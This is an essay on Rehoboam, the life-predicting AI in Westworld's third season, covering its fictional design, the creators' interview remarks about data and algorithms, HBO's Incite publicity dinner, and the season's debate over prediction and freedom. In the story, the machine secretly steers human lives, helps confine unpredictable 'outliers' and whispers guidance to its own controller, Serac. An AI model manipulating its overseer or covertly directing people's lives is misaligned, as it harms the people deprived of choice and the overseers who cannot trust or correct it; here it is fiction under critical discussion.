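# Lisa Joy on Rehoboam: prediction and control in Westworld's third season

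## What are Rehoboam and Incite?

Rehoboam is a fictional computer system in the third season of *Westworld*, a science-fiction series that ran on HBO from 2016 to 2022. It predicts the course of each person's life from data about them, then steers them along that course. Incite is the fictional data company that runs it.

Lisa Joy created *Westworld* with her husband, Jonathan Nolan. Joy, an American writer and director, trained as a lawyer and was studying for the bar when a sample script helped her get her first television job, on the comedy-drama *Pushing Daisies*. She and Nolan wrote the episode that introduces Rehoboam, which aired on March 15, 2020, and Nolan directed it.

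### Hosts and loops

*Westworld* takes its premise from Michael Crichton's 1973 film of the same name. The Delos company runs a theme park styled after the American West and populated by hosts, androids that pass for humans. Paying visitors, called guests, may treat the hosts as they like. The blogger emshort (2016) noted in *These Violent Delights* that it soon becomes clear most guests come to misbehave, and that all of this happens within storylines the park's narrative designers wrote.

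A host acts out a routine, which the show calls a loop, and after a death or a reset it starts again with no memory of the last time. ACMI, the Australian museum of screen culture, describes Dolores Abernathy, the first host, as a rancher's wholesome daughter whose loop has her lover, Teddy, murdered in front of her over and over. Once she begins to remember earlier loops, she turns on the people who run the park, and by the end of the second season she has escaped.

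That season also applies the idea of the loop to the guests. Delos had let them think nobody was watching while scanners hidden in their hats recorded them. William had pitched the park to his father-in-law, company head James Delos, as market research, a way to learn what people really want. Nerdist's *WESTWORLD Season 3 Set to Deliver on the Show's Best Idea* criticized the second season for then dropping this idea and using the data for a more familiar science-fiction purpose, helping humans cheat death by copying their minds.

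In the season's finale, Dolores and another host, Bernard, enter the Forge, the archive where Delos keeps its guests' minds. The program in charge of it tells them that the copies kept failing because the engineers had made them too complicated: "The truth is that a human is just a brief algorithm." According to The Daily Dot, it took only 10,247 lines of code to recreate James Delos. However many scenarios the program ran, he always abandoned his son Logan the last time Logan asked for help.

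Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3*, an explainer from early in the third season's run, infers that if Delos could find this out on an island, another company could do the same on the mainland with a powerful enough computer. The new story depends on this inference, but it is a loose one. Delos ran one man through scenes from a life it had already recorded, whereas Incite has to forecast what a man will do ten years from now, among millions of other people. Even if a short program can describe each person, it doesn't follow that their interactions are simple. The series accepts the inference without defending it.

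The third season opens three months after the hosts' massacre in the park, and much of it takes place in Los Angeles in the 2050s. Sources differ on the exact year. The Ringer (2020) gives 2053, while Doux Reviews' *Westworld* (2020) and the advertising site Love the Work, in an entry for HBO's publicity campaign, give 2058. Dolores has come to the city under a false identity. Joy told *Variety*, in an interview that Cheat Sheet quotes, that the humans Dolores meets there are "a lot like hosts".

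### What Incite promises

In November 2019, before the season began, HBO released a one-minute advertisement for Incite. According to Hypebeast's *Newest 'Westworld' Season 3 Teaser Highlights Shady Tech Company Incite, Inc* (2019), it premiered at a panel held by the technology magazine *WIRED* on the promise and peril of data. It could pass for a real corporate advertisement. Jefferson Mays, as the co-founder Liam Dempsey Sr., speaks over images of a spinning globe and medical robots. "The world is complex, complicated, messy," he begins. "But life doesn't have to be." He offers to protect the climate and to find the viewer an exciting career. The closing line, which CBR quotes, reveals that the company wants to make the viewer's other choices: "With Incite, the only choice you'll have to make is us."

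A website for the company went further in the same style, with the slogan "If data is destiny, then you chart the path." The "About us" text, which Bleeding Cool's *Westworld Season 3* reprinted, credits Incite's results to a "revolutionary strategy engine" and describes chaos as "merely a pattern waiting to be uncovered". It also assures visitors that "your data doesn't work for us — we work for you". The services on offer included showing customers who their real friends are, winning them their dream job and playing them the tune stuck in their head.

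In January 2020 HBO staged an Incite dinner for more than 200 guests at CES, the consumer-electronics trade show. Performers at each table knew things about the diners. Bustle's *Is Incite From 'Westworld' Based On A Real Company?* draws on Dino-Ray Ramos, a reporter for the trade publication *Deadline*, who heard nothing about himself that a quick web search wouldn't turn up. Other guests heard details about their children. Everyone went home with a card of personal details, including the exact age at which they would die.

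All this publicity addresses the individual as a customer who hands over data and gets good advice back. In the episodes, however, people in the 2050s did not knowingly agree to what the company does with their records, and the results go to those who have power over them. Nerdist, writing before the season aired, thought Incite was more frightening than Delos because Delos stole its data while Incite merely asked for it.

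### How the machine works

The show never presents the mathematics behind Rehoboam, so any account of it must rely on dialogue, on-screen graphics and what critics inferred as the episodes aired.

In the third episode, "The Absence of Field", Dolores lists the data Incite has recorded: "Every purchase, job search, doctor visit, romantic choice, call, text." Some of it may have come through phone service, since one character's phone briefly shows Incite as his mobile carrier. Opinio Juris' *International Law and Popular Culture Symposium* (2021) takes this as a possible reference to AT&T, T-Mobile and Sprint, American carriers caught selling their customers' location data. Much of the data must be old, because according to SlashFilm's *What Happened This Week On 'Westworld' Season 3*, Dolores explains that Rehoboam took in everyone's raw data before there were privacy laws. (Incite's website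 mentions a Privacy Act of 2039.) But some of it must be recent, because the forecasts change with events. While hired killers are hunting one man, Dolores's agent inside Incite tells her that the company has sharply lowered his life expectancy.

Rehoboam uses these records to build what Dolores calls "a mirror world of this world". Critics read the phrase in two ways. Firstpost describes composites of everyone, something like a stand-in for each living person. Britt, in *'Westworld' is teasing another surprise Host, but it's not who you think*, takes the mirror world to be a database of the ways people's lives will probably turn out, not a simulation full of copies. The dialogue doesn't make clear which reading is right. In both, Rehoboam makes a forecast for each person, which can include the time, place and manner of their death.

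Rehoboam is also supposed to use its forecasts to plan people's lives. Liam Dempsey Jr., who inherited his father's position at Incite, tells Dolores in the first episode that his father saw unrealized potential as the world's biggest problem, and believed the world would be better "if you could chart a course for every single person". Dolores answers in the company's own language, "A path for everyone." According to Selcke's article *Westworld* (2020), the machine guides people along a path it selects, to prevent the kind of catastrophe that its creator, Engerraund Serac, lived through as a boy.

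Judging by the early episodes, the computer in Los Angeles guides people mostly through other people's decisions. Employers turn applicants down because of what the system forecasts for them. Firstpost says the chance of finding a partner also depends on the system's assessment, and compares the result to a caste system designed and enforced by an AI. The people it disadvantages hear a kinder description. "They say it's a meritocracy," says Caleb Nichols, a construction worker. "The system picks the right people for the right jobs."

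This leaves it unclear where the steering happens. Rehoboam may only predict, while banks, employers and officials steer people by acting on its predictions. Or it may pick each person's path and arrange for them to follow it. Dolores's phrasing fits either reading, since her "they" could mean Incite, the machine or everybody who consults it. The distinction matters for blame, because a forecaster whose clients misuse a forecast has done something different from a planner who assigns a man to a building site.

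Finally, Rehoboam monitors its own plan. Between scenes, the first episode shows a graphic with terms such as "Divergences", "Anomalies" and "Elevated Scrutiny". Den of Geek plausibly reads these as Rehoboam's internal reports, which continually compare what people are doing with what it predicted. When something small changes, Rehoboam can adjust the probabilities, as it does with the hunted man's life expectancy. When a divergence is large, people have to act. Rehoboam registers a threat three months after the massacre, but Liam cannot find the cause because the system shut him out after his father's death. Serac, who has sole control of it, works out that the threat is Dolores and presses another host, Maeve, into fighting her.

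It is less clear why Dolores got so far. Britt suggests, while admitting it is a guess, that Rehoboam did not account for self-aware hosts leaving the park and interfering in human society. The show has a separate word, "outlier", for a human who does not fit the machine's plan.

### Caleb's forecast

Caleb is the season's detailed example of a person living under Rehoboam. He is a former soldier whose friend Francis died in combat, and he talks by phone to a program for veterans that imitates Francis. He cannot get better work than construction, so he adds to his pay with small crimes that he finds through an app called Rico. In the first episode he finds Dolores bleeding from a gunshot wound and helps her. In the third she saves him by killing two men who are about to throw him off a ledge, then takes him to breakfast.

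She has deliberately chosen the diner Caleb visits on the same day every year, and she orders his usual meal down to the number of cherries in the milkshake. Then she shows him a transcript of a conversation he had with a waitress there when he was eight, on the day his mother abandoned him at the diner. His mother later went into an institution to be treated for schizophrenia. Dolores also has a tablet that displays his likely futures, much like the tablets park staff used to read and adjust hosts.

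Afterwards they go to a pier, where Rehoboam predicts Caleb will kill himself in 10 to 12 years. His profile says "Marriage not recommended", and, in The Ringer's reading, the only jobs left open to him involve manual labour or carrying a gun. Dolores tells him that nobody will invest in a man who is going to kill himself, but "by not investing, they ensure the outcome". She says it isn't about who he is, but "about who they'll let you become".

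This is a self-fulfilling prediction, a forecast that comes true because people act on it. It is even more circular than Dolores describes. Den of Geek explains the forecast with facts a statistician might use: Caleb is unmarried, he is a veteran who probably has post-traumatic stress, and he often visits the pier. But the same system advises against his marrying, so it helps create one of the risk factors behind its own forecast, which will look more accurate the longer he stays single.

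The forecast that Caleb is likely to die this way might still be accurate, given his history, isolation and dead-end work. But an employer needs to know how likely he would be to die this way if somebody gave him a decent job. The profile doesn't include that estimate, and a machine trained only on a world where men like Caleb never get such jobs would have little data for making it.

Dolores's version also calls for some caution. She is recruiting Caleb for a revolution when she tells him that "a man like you might've had a chance" before the system existed, and the episode shows no one with a similar record whom an employer hired anyway. The audience has only her word that the withheld chances would have saved him. Caleb believes her and agrees to help her shut Rehoboam down.

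### The name

The biblical Rehoboam was the son of King Solomon and the grandson of David. His harsh treatment of the northern tribes of Israel drove them to revolt, and he kept only the smaller kingdom of Judah. The parallel is clear in the fifth episode, "Genre", where earlier versions of the machine are called Saul, David and Solomon. As The Daily Dot pointed out, these were the first three kings of a united Israel, in order. Solomon was the first version to show real promise. According to the fan-written Westworld Wiki, it processed historical data in 2039 and correctly "predicted" the previous few decades. The elder Dempsey, who was paying for the project, scoffed at a machine that could predict the past. His objection had some merit, but testing a model on known outcomes is an ordinary way to find out whether it works.

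Nolan told *Insider* that the name Rehoboam had "actually nothing to do with the biblical reference" and was a homage to *Stand on Zanzibar*, John Brunner's 1968 novel about an overcrowded and heavily computerized future. In the novel, the General Technics corporation keeps its AI, Shalmaneser, named after an Assyrian king, in the lobby of its building. Nolan loved that idea and put Rehoboam, a huge sphere, in the lobby of Incite, where schoolchildren can walk around it without learning anything about what it does.

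Selcke, who reported the exchange, thought the sequence of kings matched too neatly for the Bible to have played no part. That seems right. Brunner can explain the lobby and the habit of naming computers after ancient kings, but the order of Saul, David, Solomon and Rehoboam comes only from the Bible.

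## What did Joy and Nolan say about the real technology behind it?

Almost two years before Rehoboam appeared on screen, Joy described the kind of AI that worried her. In May 2018, while the second season was airing, the radio presenter Jeremy Hobson asked her whether the plot about Delos recording its guests related to the news about Facebook and other companies' use of data. Joy said yes, and that she and Nolan had been thinking about it for a long time. In the interview, WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI*, she said she was more afraid of an intelligence without a body than of humanlike robots. She feared it "will fool us into trusting it with data", which people hand over as if doing so had no repercussions. She said such an intelligence can do even more damage than one limited to a physical form.

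Joy's remark may be an early description of Rehoboam. Nolan told Perry, in *Aaron Paul, class war and Common People*, an article for *The Independent*, that he and Joy had pitched the third season to HBO on their way out of the pitch for the pilot. But Hobson had asked about Delos, which recorded its guests in secret, so they never trusted anyone with their data. Joy's point about misplaced trust best fits the Incite of the advertisements, which asks people for their records, rather than the Incite of the episodes, which took much of its data before any law could stop it.

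She also told Hobson that the show was a cautionary tale about hubris. She said people have a drive to invent and don't "pump the brakes" because they assume they can always control what they created.

A month later Joy and Nolan spoke at E3, a video-game trade show. The Verge's *Westworld creator on the future of AI* quotes Joy as doubting that humans are "as complex as we think we are". She called people "susceptible to hacks psychologically", and said it was easy to sort information gathered in bulk so that tribalism overrides any sense of what people have in common. The second-season finale, which aired later that month, took her doubt about human complexity much further when the program in the Forge called a human "a brief algorithm".

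Being simple and being hackable are different weaknesses, though. A man who can be swayed by any frightening advertisement is easy to influence, but nobody can forecast his vote without knowing which advertisements he will see. Rehoboam is supposed to forecast people and influence them, but Joy's later remarks about real technology are nearly all about influence, which a much less capable machine could manage.

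### Joy in 2020

Joy said little about data when the third season came out. Her clearest statement is in a short feature, quoted by Den of Geek, that HBO showed after the first episode. Between social media, location tracking, phone calls and emails, she said, "there is a digital trail for each of us". In the same feature, Nolan asked, "What if 30 more years elapse of exactly the trajectory we're on now?"

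Den of Geek treats the two remarks as a joint statement of the season's vision, but Joy describes the present, while Nolan extrapolates from it. Joy claims only that the records exist, which is hard to dispute. She doesn't address whether anybody could use them to work out how a person's life will go. Den of Geek asked what would happen if "tracking" turned into "determining", and that step should not be attributed to Joy.

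Joy and Nolan also discussed the season in a video for *Variety*. Gizmodo's *Westworld‘s Creators Preview What to Expect in the Third Season* summarizes them as saying that people's lives in the show's future, and perhaps now, are not so different from the hosts' lives. Joy made the comparison herself when she told *Variety* that the humans Dolores meets are "a lot like hosts". Gizmodo adds that a worker in late capitalism plays a role much as a host does in a simulation, which sounds like Gizmodo's own interpretation. In *The Independent*, Joy spoke only about the planned ending of the series, while Nolan said Dolores is somewhat surprised to find that the real world has an underclass.

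The November 2020 disc release included a quarter-hour feature with Joy and Nolan, "We Live in a Technocracy", which Sci-Fi Bulletin (2020) considered the most substantial of the extras. TheTVDB's *We Live In A Technocracy* (2022), a database entry for the feature, describes it as covering the parallels between the show and the effects of data mining and algorithmic determinism in everyday life.

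### Nolan's argument

Nolan arrived at the phrase "algorithmic determinism" in stages. In the 2018 radio interview, he said he did not expect AI to develop as it does in *Westworld*, which he called "a flight of fancy, and a parable". He was more concerned about Facebook. He described social media as "a dress rehearsal for AI" and said society had failed it, since no government agency was responsible for monitoring or regulating AI. At E3, he said we would be lucky if the future looked like *Westworld*. He said that algorithms were already driving more and more of people's lives and that data has no conscience. He told the audience to be scared of "artificial stupidity" instead of artificial intelligence.

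At San Diego Comic-Con in July 2019, Nolan said algorithmic determinism was one of the third season's big themes. He explained it through what he called the Netflix effect, in which the service tracks what you watch, then determines what you will watch next. "Just picture that applied to every part of your whole life," he said, according to The Playlist's *Jonathan Nolan Explains How ‘Blade Runner’ Influenced ‘Westworld’ Season 3*. He added that technologists, whom he didn't name, talk about algorithmic determinism in hushed terms because they know they have already built it. He also said that the third season discards metaphor and deals with the world as it is. This is consistent with his use of "parable" in 2018, when he was talking about a park full of androids and already thought of the algorithms as real.

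Before the season began, Nolan made the argument at length in Entertainment Weekly's interview *Westworld showrunner*, in which Joy does not speak. He starts with power, saying the season's world is "basically a straight line" from the present, with a technological elite and more and more capital in the hands of a small group. He finds "the means of production" an almost quaint name for what this group controls. A factory owner decides where people work and what they make, but this group's companies also help create people's political opinions and shape how they deal with their friends and families.

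Nolan also argues that recommendation algorithms narrow what people see. He grew up with four broadcast networks and a second dial for the odder channels. He admits that broadcasters decided what everyone watched, but says viewers came across ideas they might not have met otherwise. A service that recommends only what its algorithm predicts you will like removes those chance encounters. In politics, it leaves people reading news that affirms what they already believe. Nolan calls a world built to cater to the first thing you showed an interest in "inherently limiting and frightening".

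The interviewer then suggests that the early seasons were about people caught in their own behavioural loops, while this one is about technology that predicts and shapes behaviour. Nolan agrees completely and says there is "a feedback loop between the two". He doesn't explain how the loop works, but we can reconstruct it from his Netflix example. Someone watches two crime dramas in his first week. The service infers that he likes crime dramas and fills his screen with them, so he picks a third from those, and his record now contains stronger evidence that he likes them. The prediction is self-fulfilling, like Caleb's forecast.

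Nolan concedes that the only reason people aren't terrified of these technologies is that they can see the technologies "really don't work". Nobody watches only the shows a platform recommends or buys only what it advertises. He expects that as the technology improves, people will have to ask whether they have "engineered freewill out of the human race", or whether they ever had it.

This concession weakens the argument more than Nolan acknowledges. The feedback loop works only if people choose mostly from what the system shows them. A viewer who watches a documentary on a friend's advice instead breaks the loop and gives the service some evidence against its guess. Elsewhere in the interview, Nolan says that these technologies are "now leading us around by the nose" and that the algorithm has already started driving, which is hard to reconcile with their not working. Perhaps he means that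 a system can be bad at picking one person's next film and still change which news millions of people read. That would be consistent, but it is a claim about crowds, and the season's story is about forecasting individuals.

The comparison with Netflix is also weak because viewers can ignore a recommendation without consequence, whereas Caleb's goes to employers, who act on it. Another passage of the interview comes closer to his situation. Nolan mentions Boeing as a case of corporate cynicism that no writer could outdo, and the interviewer brings up the crashes of its 737 Max airliners, in which automated systems forced the planes down while the pilots struggled to override them. Nolan calls this an apt metaphor for a "semiautomatic society", one that has handed its difficult, complicated or legally awkward decisions to algorithms. He gives the example of a company that has become the main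 source of news for much of the world but claims to have no editorial responsibility at all. An employer who rejects Caleb on the system's recommendation is doing something similar. Nobody takes responsibility for the decision, which would be a problem even if the algorithm were mediocre.

SYFY WIRE's *Westworld's Jonathan Nolan on building the present-based future of S3* quotes a clip for the disc release in which Nolan repeated the idea of a straight line. He named "an ever-widening chasm between the haves and the have nots" among the trends he had in mind, and said the aim was to carry them forward three decades, not necessarily to their extreme. That is a reasonable way to design a fictional city, but it doesn't show whether the trends will continue. Rehoboam is also an extreme case rather than a moderate extension of a film recommender, since it can predict on which pier a man will kill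 himself in ten years' time.

Nolan had been writing about machines of this kind for years. Before *Westworld* he created *Person of Interest*, a CBS crime series that WIRED's *Fallout Producer Jonathan Nolan on AI* describes as the story of a solitary tech billionaire who builds surveillance software to stop crime before it happens. Incite also has a rich founder, a computer that watches everybody and a promise to prevent harm. The earlier machine only looks for crimes, while Rehoboam also recommends whom people should marry.

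### Where they differ

Nolan usually begins with companies, asking who owns the technology, what it shows people and why nobody regulates it. Joy usually begins with the technology's users, who trust too easily and whose minds are easy to hack. Breaking up or regulating the companies might do a lot of good if Nolan is right, but if Joy is right, the next company could still exploit the same weakness.

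Some of this difference fits what Joy has said about her work in general. Stanford Magazine's *Westworld's Wrangler* (2019) reports that the feelings the characters evoke, whether they are human or android, motivate her more than "all the intellectualism and the philosophy." She also used the show's vocabulary to describe her own life of work and children, saying "My loop is very small." But she is familiar with the technical side. She worked as a consultant at McKinsey, and her days on the series could include background research on technology.

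There is some reason not to make too much of the contrast between Joy and Nolan. The evidence for Nolan's views is largely one long interview about technology that he gave alone, while the evidence for Joy's is short answers to whatever journalists asked. They also agree on a good deal. Both told Hobson in 2018 that humanlike robots were the lesser worry, and Joy's remark at E3 about tribalism is close to Nolan's later complaint about siloed news.

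### Dinner with Incite

At CES in January 2020, HBO held publicity dinners that showed journalists, on a small scale, what a company could do with their digital trails. Nothing in the dinners counts as a statement by Joy.

Guests began by filling in a registration form. According to Input (2020), a technology site that sent two writers, the form included questions such as "Are you anxious about the future?" and optional fields for their Twitter and Instagram names. Michael Prospero, who described his evening in Tom's Guide's *HBO’s Westworld dinner at CES 2020 teased a future without free will* (2020), was wary and gave only his Twitter name and some cursory answers. According to HBO's award entry on Love the Work, its team then "harvested data from guests' digital footprints" and compiled a dossier.

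Prospero was eating tuna tartare when a voice behind him said that Melvin and Walter would approve. The speaker meant his cats but got one name wrong, as Melvin is actually called Mervin. At the other dinner, staff knew that one of *Input*'s writers collected Nikes, had recently changed jobs and had been to France and Italy. They asked his colleague Ryan about his long-term relationship, using details that must have come from his partner's posts. Ryan laughed when staff mentioned his own Instagram stories from that day, but the questions about his relationship unsettled him. Those questions illustrate a problem with Joy's phrase, since other people leave part of a person's digital trail.

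The organizers seated guests by shared interests and gave them personal menus. Ryan got gnocchi, one of his favourite dishes. The staff still had to ask whether people wanted red or white wine, a basic choice that *Input*'s writer thought Incite could have made for them. At Prospero's table, the hostess asked a diner who her hero was. The diner named her father, a retired New York firefighter, and the conversation turned to the September 11 attacks, which clearly affected someone else at the table.

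Later the master of ceremonies presented one diner's life to the room, including her birth, high school, marriage and career. He also showed how it might have gone if she had studied abroad and met someone there instead of staying with her high-school sweetheart. Prospero and *Input*'s writer each suspected that the diner at their dinner was an actor. HBO's entry doesn't confirm this, but it describes actors posing as fellow guests and working from more than 600 pages of script.

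Reactions were mixed. Prospero decided during the meal to delete all his social media accounts. He also asked sensible questions, such as who defines an "optimal" choice and whether a company that profits from its recommendations would recommend what is good for you. The writer for *Input* found the evening creepy but said he would do it again. In its award entry, HBO claims that many guests deleted their profiles and reports more than 250 million media impressions, but it had a reason to present the event as a success.

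The dinner showed how much strangers can find out, which supports what Joy said about the trail, but it showed very little about prediction. People read other people's posts and actors recited them, sometimes wrongly. The only real forecast was the life expectancy on each guest's card. Prospero's was 109 years, 5 months and 3 days, which surprised him given how much red meat he had eaten.

### Joy since 2022

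By the time the fourth season came out in June 2022, Joy had moved further from the idea that a dangerous AI has to be clever. She told Rappler that sentient robots weren't her greatest fear. She doubted that people would survive as a culture long enough to fight them, because "much simpler algorithms" could break the culture first. Her example was social media, which she described as a very simple algorithm with a profound effect on humans, who have not evolved to deal with it.

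In Rotten Tomatoes' *Westworld Cast and Creator Lisa Joy Tease Season 4's 'Parasitic' Threat* (2022), Joy said that the world had been through two pandemics, the coronavirus and the "parasitic effect" on the mind of relying on social media during lockdown. She said it had become harder to tell real news from propaganda, and she worried about the confidence and self-image of children who grow up with social media. The metaphor was new, and it also helped promote the fourth season, which had a parasite in it. But she had raised the same underlying worry at E3 four years earlier, and was now extending it to children.

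HBO cancelled the series later that year, and soon afterwards ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation. Joy greeted it and Bing's chatbot on Twitter with "Welcome to Westworld!" In March 2023 she told Pickard (2023), in *The Joy of sci-fi*, that when writing the show she had been more concerned with the hackability of humans than of machines. She said that hacking people only required understanding their core drives and playing to them, and that targeted advertising showed how easily this works. She added that AI "doesn't even need to be that powerful" to affect whole nations and cultures.

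This position is more defensible than the premise of the third season, in which Rehoboam has to be right about Caleb. A company that exploits people's wish for approval can use the same method on millions of them without knowing what any one of them will be doing in 2030. It can be wrong about most of them and still make money.

Two days after that interview appeared, Joy spoke at Series Mania, a television festival in Lille. She said *Westworld* had been science fiction when they started, but "now it's much more like a documentary film". We Are Actors' *‘Westworld’ Showrunner Lisa Joy on How A.I. is Turning the Sci-Fi Show* quotes her citing ChatGPT and other advances in AI as the reason. Taken literally, the line is an exaggeration, and how close it is to the truth depends on which part of the show she meant. A chatbot resembles the hosts, or the program that talks to Caleb in his dead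 friend's voice, but it is not evidence that anyone can predict the course of a person's life as Rehoboam does.

Joy had also grown more fearful. In 2022 she had treated sentient machines as less of a concern than simple algorithms, but she now told Pickard that a "super intelligence" was about to permeate the world, and asked how people would control it, legislate for it and put safeguards on it. Nolan had complained in 2018 that no government agency was doing this.

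## Does the season show that guidance by a machine destroys freedom?

In 2023 Joy was asking how people would control a superintelligence. Engerraund Serac, the villain of the third season, thinks instead that people will destroy themselves unless a machine controls them, and the season gives him some reasons.

### Serac's case

As children, Serac and his brother, Jean Mi, saw the nuclear destruction of Paris. As adults, they built a system to foresee and prevent such catastrophes, using data from Liam Dempsey Sr., who mostly wanted to make money. "For the first time, history has an author, a system," Serac says in a line that TV Tropes quotes. He adds that the system was working until very recently.

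If Serac is right, more cities would be destroyed as Paris was without Rehoboam, and the people killed would have no choices at all. Most people did not choose freely before the machine existed either. Parents, banks, employers and luck closed off most careers to them, without preventing any wars. Under Rehoboam the great majority live in peace, and few notice that they are being guided.

However, the season offers little evidence for this. It never explains the destruction of Paris, and Faucheux (2021) calls Serac's plot "cartoonish at best" in *Westworld, Seasons 2-3*, an otherwise favourable scholarly review. Nobody can say how many wars there would have been without Rehoboam. The peace is also patchy, and at most Serac has prevented the largest disasters. Faucheux points out that police work as mercenaries, that killers routinely escape consequences, and that Serac threatens Brazil's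 president with a coup.

Serac also makes an exception for himself. Dempsey objected when he found out what Serac was doing to people who didn't fit the plan, so Serac killed him and staged a plane crash. TV Obsessive, a television criticism site, quotes Serac on the "little white spaces" in which randomness creates "a truly free space", and he used one of them to kill Dempsey. Doux Reviews (2020) observed that even the greedy Dempsey understood in the end that nobody has the right to control everyone's fate.

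### The outliers

The Ringer's *Does Dolores Actually Want to Save Humanity From Serac?* explains that Rehoboam can predict the behaviour of 99.5 percent of humanity. Serac found it easier to remove the other 0.5 percent, about 40 million people at today's population, than to improve the forecasts or accept the gaps. He sends some outliers to war and locks others in a facility where, as The A.V. Club describes it, he can experiment on "editing" them. His brother, Jean Mi, is one of them. Serac's excuse is that Jean Mi was planning to murder Dempsey, whom Serac himself later murdered.

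Serac calls the outliers "agitators you couldn't predict or control", which groups dangerous people with those who are only hard to predict. Quarantine would be a poor comparison for their confinement, because a doctor who quarantines a patient can name the disease. If Rehoboam can't predict what an outlier will do, it can't predict that he will do harm. Jean Mi is an exception, because Serac had caught him plotting.

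Caleb is an outlier too, and his memory of how Francis died is false. The A.V. Club's *Secrets are revealed in an unrevealing way on Westworld* covers the episode in which he learns that Serac's facility reprogrammed him, that he then hunted other outliers, and that he shot Francis himself. The Spool calls him a case study in the system's control. The reprogramming makes the forecast of his suicide look worse, because employers were rejecting him partly for damage that Serac's own people had done.

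Faucheux defends the season on these grounds, describing Rehoboam as "eugenic population control" and the hosts and humans as victims of the same kind of system. The advice against Caleb's marrying supports that reading, whether or not Serac is a believable villain.

### Dolores's objections

In "Genre", the fifth episode, Dolores confronts Liam Dempsey Jr. on a subway train. "The system has written their life story, they should get to read it," she says. She calls it "their fate, their data" and accuses Incite of stealing it. She is making several complaints, which would need different remedies.

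Joy objects that people never consented, and those who believe they live in a meritocracy can't have agreed to a plan. A more honest company could meet this objection by asking people for their consent. Serac would probably reply that his plan only works if nearly everyone is part of it. Traffic laws also depend on nearly everyone being included, but voters can change them.

Dolores also objects that the forecasts make themselves true, as she told Caleb at the pier. Consent would not solve this, because a man who had agreed to everything would still be unable to get hired. CBR goes further and says that the machine works to bring about the suicides it predicts. Caleb's case clearly shows only that the system withholds help from him, which is bad but isn't the same as planning his death.

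Her claim that the data belongs to the people it describes is weaker, though it is the objection she acts on first. Giving Caleb a copy of his file doesn't take the original away from employers, and a forecast about him also depends on many other people's records.

### Everyone reads their file

Dolores gets Liam's key to Rehoboam. A copy of her, in the body of the Incite employee Martin Connells, uses it to send everyone in the world the machine's data on them. Violence follows almost at once. Ash, who does criminal jobs with Caleb, is so angry about the data that she shoots Liam dead. By the finale, cars are burning in Los Angeles and riot police are fighting crowds.

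The riots don't reliably support either Serac's or Dolores's view of the machine. Serac could cite them as proof that people need it, and Dolores could answer that anyone who learns that a company has secretly run their life has good reason to be furious. But people had just learned that the system was a fraud, and in some cases how they were going to die. Their reaction in the first few days is weak evidence of how they would live without Rehoboam ten years later, and the machine was still running during the riots.

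Dolores's motives are also in some doubt. Connells tells Bernard that the right information at the right time is "deadlier than any weapon", which sounds more like a plan to do harm than to return what was stolen from people. After that episode, The Ringer suspected that she was freeing humanity so that it would destroy itself. It noted that she and Serac both seemed to expect freedom to end that way, and differed only on whether they wanted it to.

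The writers conceal her real aim until the finale, so viewers can't properly weigh her case while she is acting on it. After four episodes, Berman (2020) complained in *Westworld Season 3 Is Hard Reset That Feels Like a Long Con* that the show buried its ideas about free will under "superficial confusion". The A.V. Club found the release of the files and the resulting unrest absurdly thin. This weakens the argument as well as the drama, because the season shows many burning cars but very few people deciding what to do about their forecasts.

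### How it ends

In the finale, "Crisis Theory", Caleb fights his way into Incite with a drive from Solomon, the earlier version of Rehoboam. He means to load Solomon's plan into Rehoboam, but Maeve catches him. Serac shows Caleb a forecast that the plan would end human civilization, then crushes the drive.

TV Obsessive says the forecast was that humanity had 125 years left. io9's *Westworld's Vincent Cassel on That Final Serac Twist and What's Next* says erasing Rehoboam might lead to extinction within 250 years. But in the Westworld Wiki's synopsis of *Crisis Theory*, the forecast is about uploading Solomon's plan, which never happens. Caleb therefore switches the machine off without a forecast of what will follow.

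Meanwhile Serac has connected Dolores to Rehoboam and is searching her memories for the key to the Sublime, a virtual refuge for hosts, having each memory deleted after the search. Maeve hears a voice whispering to Serac and finds she can anticipate his lines. He admits that Rehoboam guides him. In its review of the finale, Doux Reviews (2020) took this as proof that Dolores was right: "There is nothing free about the world Serac has built." Vincent Cassel, who plays Serac, told io9 that "the machine controls him".

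However, Serac connected himself to Rehoboam willingly and knew what he was agreeing to, so he is a poor example of what happened to everybody else. The twist does more to damage his credibility, since some of his arguments for keeping Rehoboam may have come from Rehoboam. The A.V. Club's *Westworld offers a shallow hope for the future* called the idea neat but complained that the show did nothing interesting with it. That seems fair, as Maeve leaves him wounded on the floor soon afterwards.

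Before that, Dolores wins Maeve over from inside her last memory, telling her that she remembers people's cruelty but chooses "to see the beauty". The Mary Sue thought the finale's reliance on emotion and sacrifice mostly succeeded. That approach works better as a farewell than as an answer to a forecast of extinction.

When Serac's technicians read Dolores's memories into Rehoboam, they unknowingly give Caleb control of it. He tells it to erase itself, then walks outside with Maeve to look at the fires. The Arts Desk found it hard to tell whether he would lead people to freedom or oblivion. The fourth season doesn't settle the matter, because humans then face a conqueror rather than the self-destruction Serac had expected. Meinecke (2023) writes in *Review of Westworld, season 4* that it opens seven years later with Charlotte Hale, who began as a copy of Dolores, trying to create a perfect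 world for hosts at humans' expense.

### Did Caleb choose freely?

Dolores arranged her first meeting with Caleb. She knew him from a Delos park for training soldiers, where he had stopped his squad from raping several hosts, including her. As he heads to Incite, a virtual assistant tells him where to go and warns him about guards. The A.V. Club's finale review reduces his "choice" to obeying "the nice robot lady". TV Obsessive asks whether he has any real agency if a machine picked him in advance. Even Faucheux, who likes the season, finds Caleb less heroic once his heroism rests on his not having abused the hosts.

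Joy and Nolan faced a similar question in 2016, after Dolores killed Robert Ford, the park's co-creator, as his final storyline required. When TVLine's *Westworld EPs Tackle Burning Finale Q* asked whether she was still doing her programmer's bidding, both rejected the idea. According to Stylist's *Westworld creators answer one of the big questions about Maeve’s free will*, Nolan also said that Maeve made her first free decision when she abandoned a scripted escape to look for her daughter. His answer suggests judging a character's freedom by whether she leaves the script.

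The test doesn't help much with Caleb. Dolores wanted him to decide whether to shut Rehoboam down, so he would have been following her plan either way. The test is also too strict. In the third episode, Dolores defines free will for Caleb in much the same way, as defying Rehoboam's plan, and TV Obsessive called that definition incomplete. If someone always did the opposite of what the machine planned, the plan would still determine their actions.

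A more useful test of Caleb's freedom is what he knows and what else he could do. For most of the season, he doesn't remember Dolores from the training park, and nobody has told him where Solomon's plan might lead. By the last scene he knows about both. Dolores's mind is gone and Rehoboam will obey him, so he could keep it running. That looks like a real choice, even though he makes it minutes after Serac orders his death.

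Maeve tells Caleb that Dolores chose him for his "capacity to choose", in a line that Paste quotes. Dolores was also predicting that a man who had once protected strangers would do the right thing again. If his choice was still free, a person can be both predictable and free. Dolores's own objection about consent also applies to Caleb's decision, since he makes it for the whole world without asking anyone.

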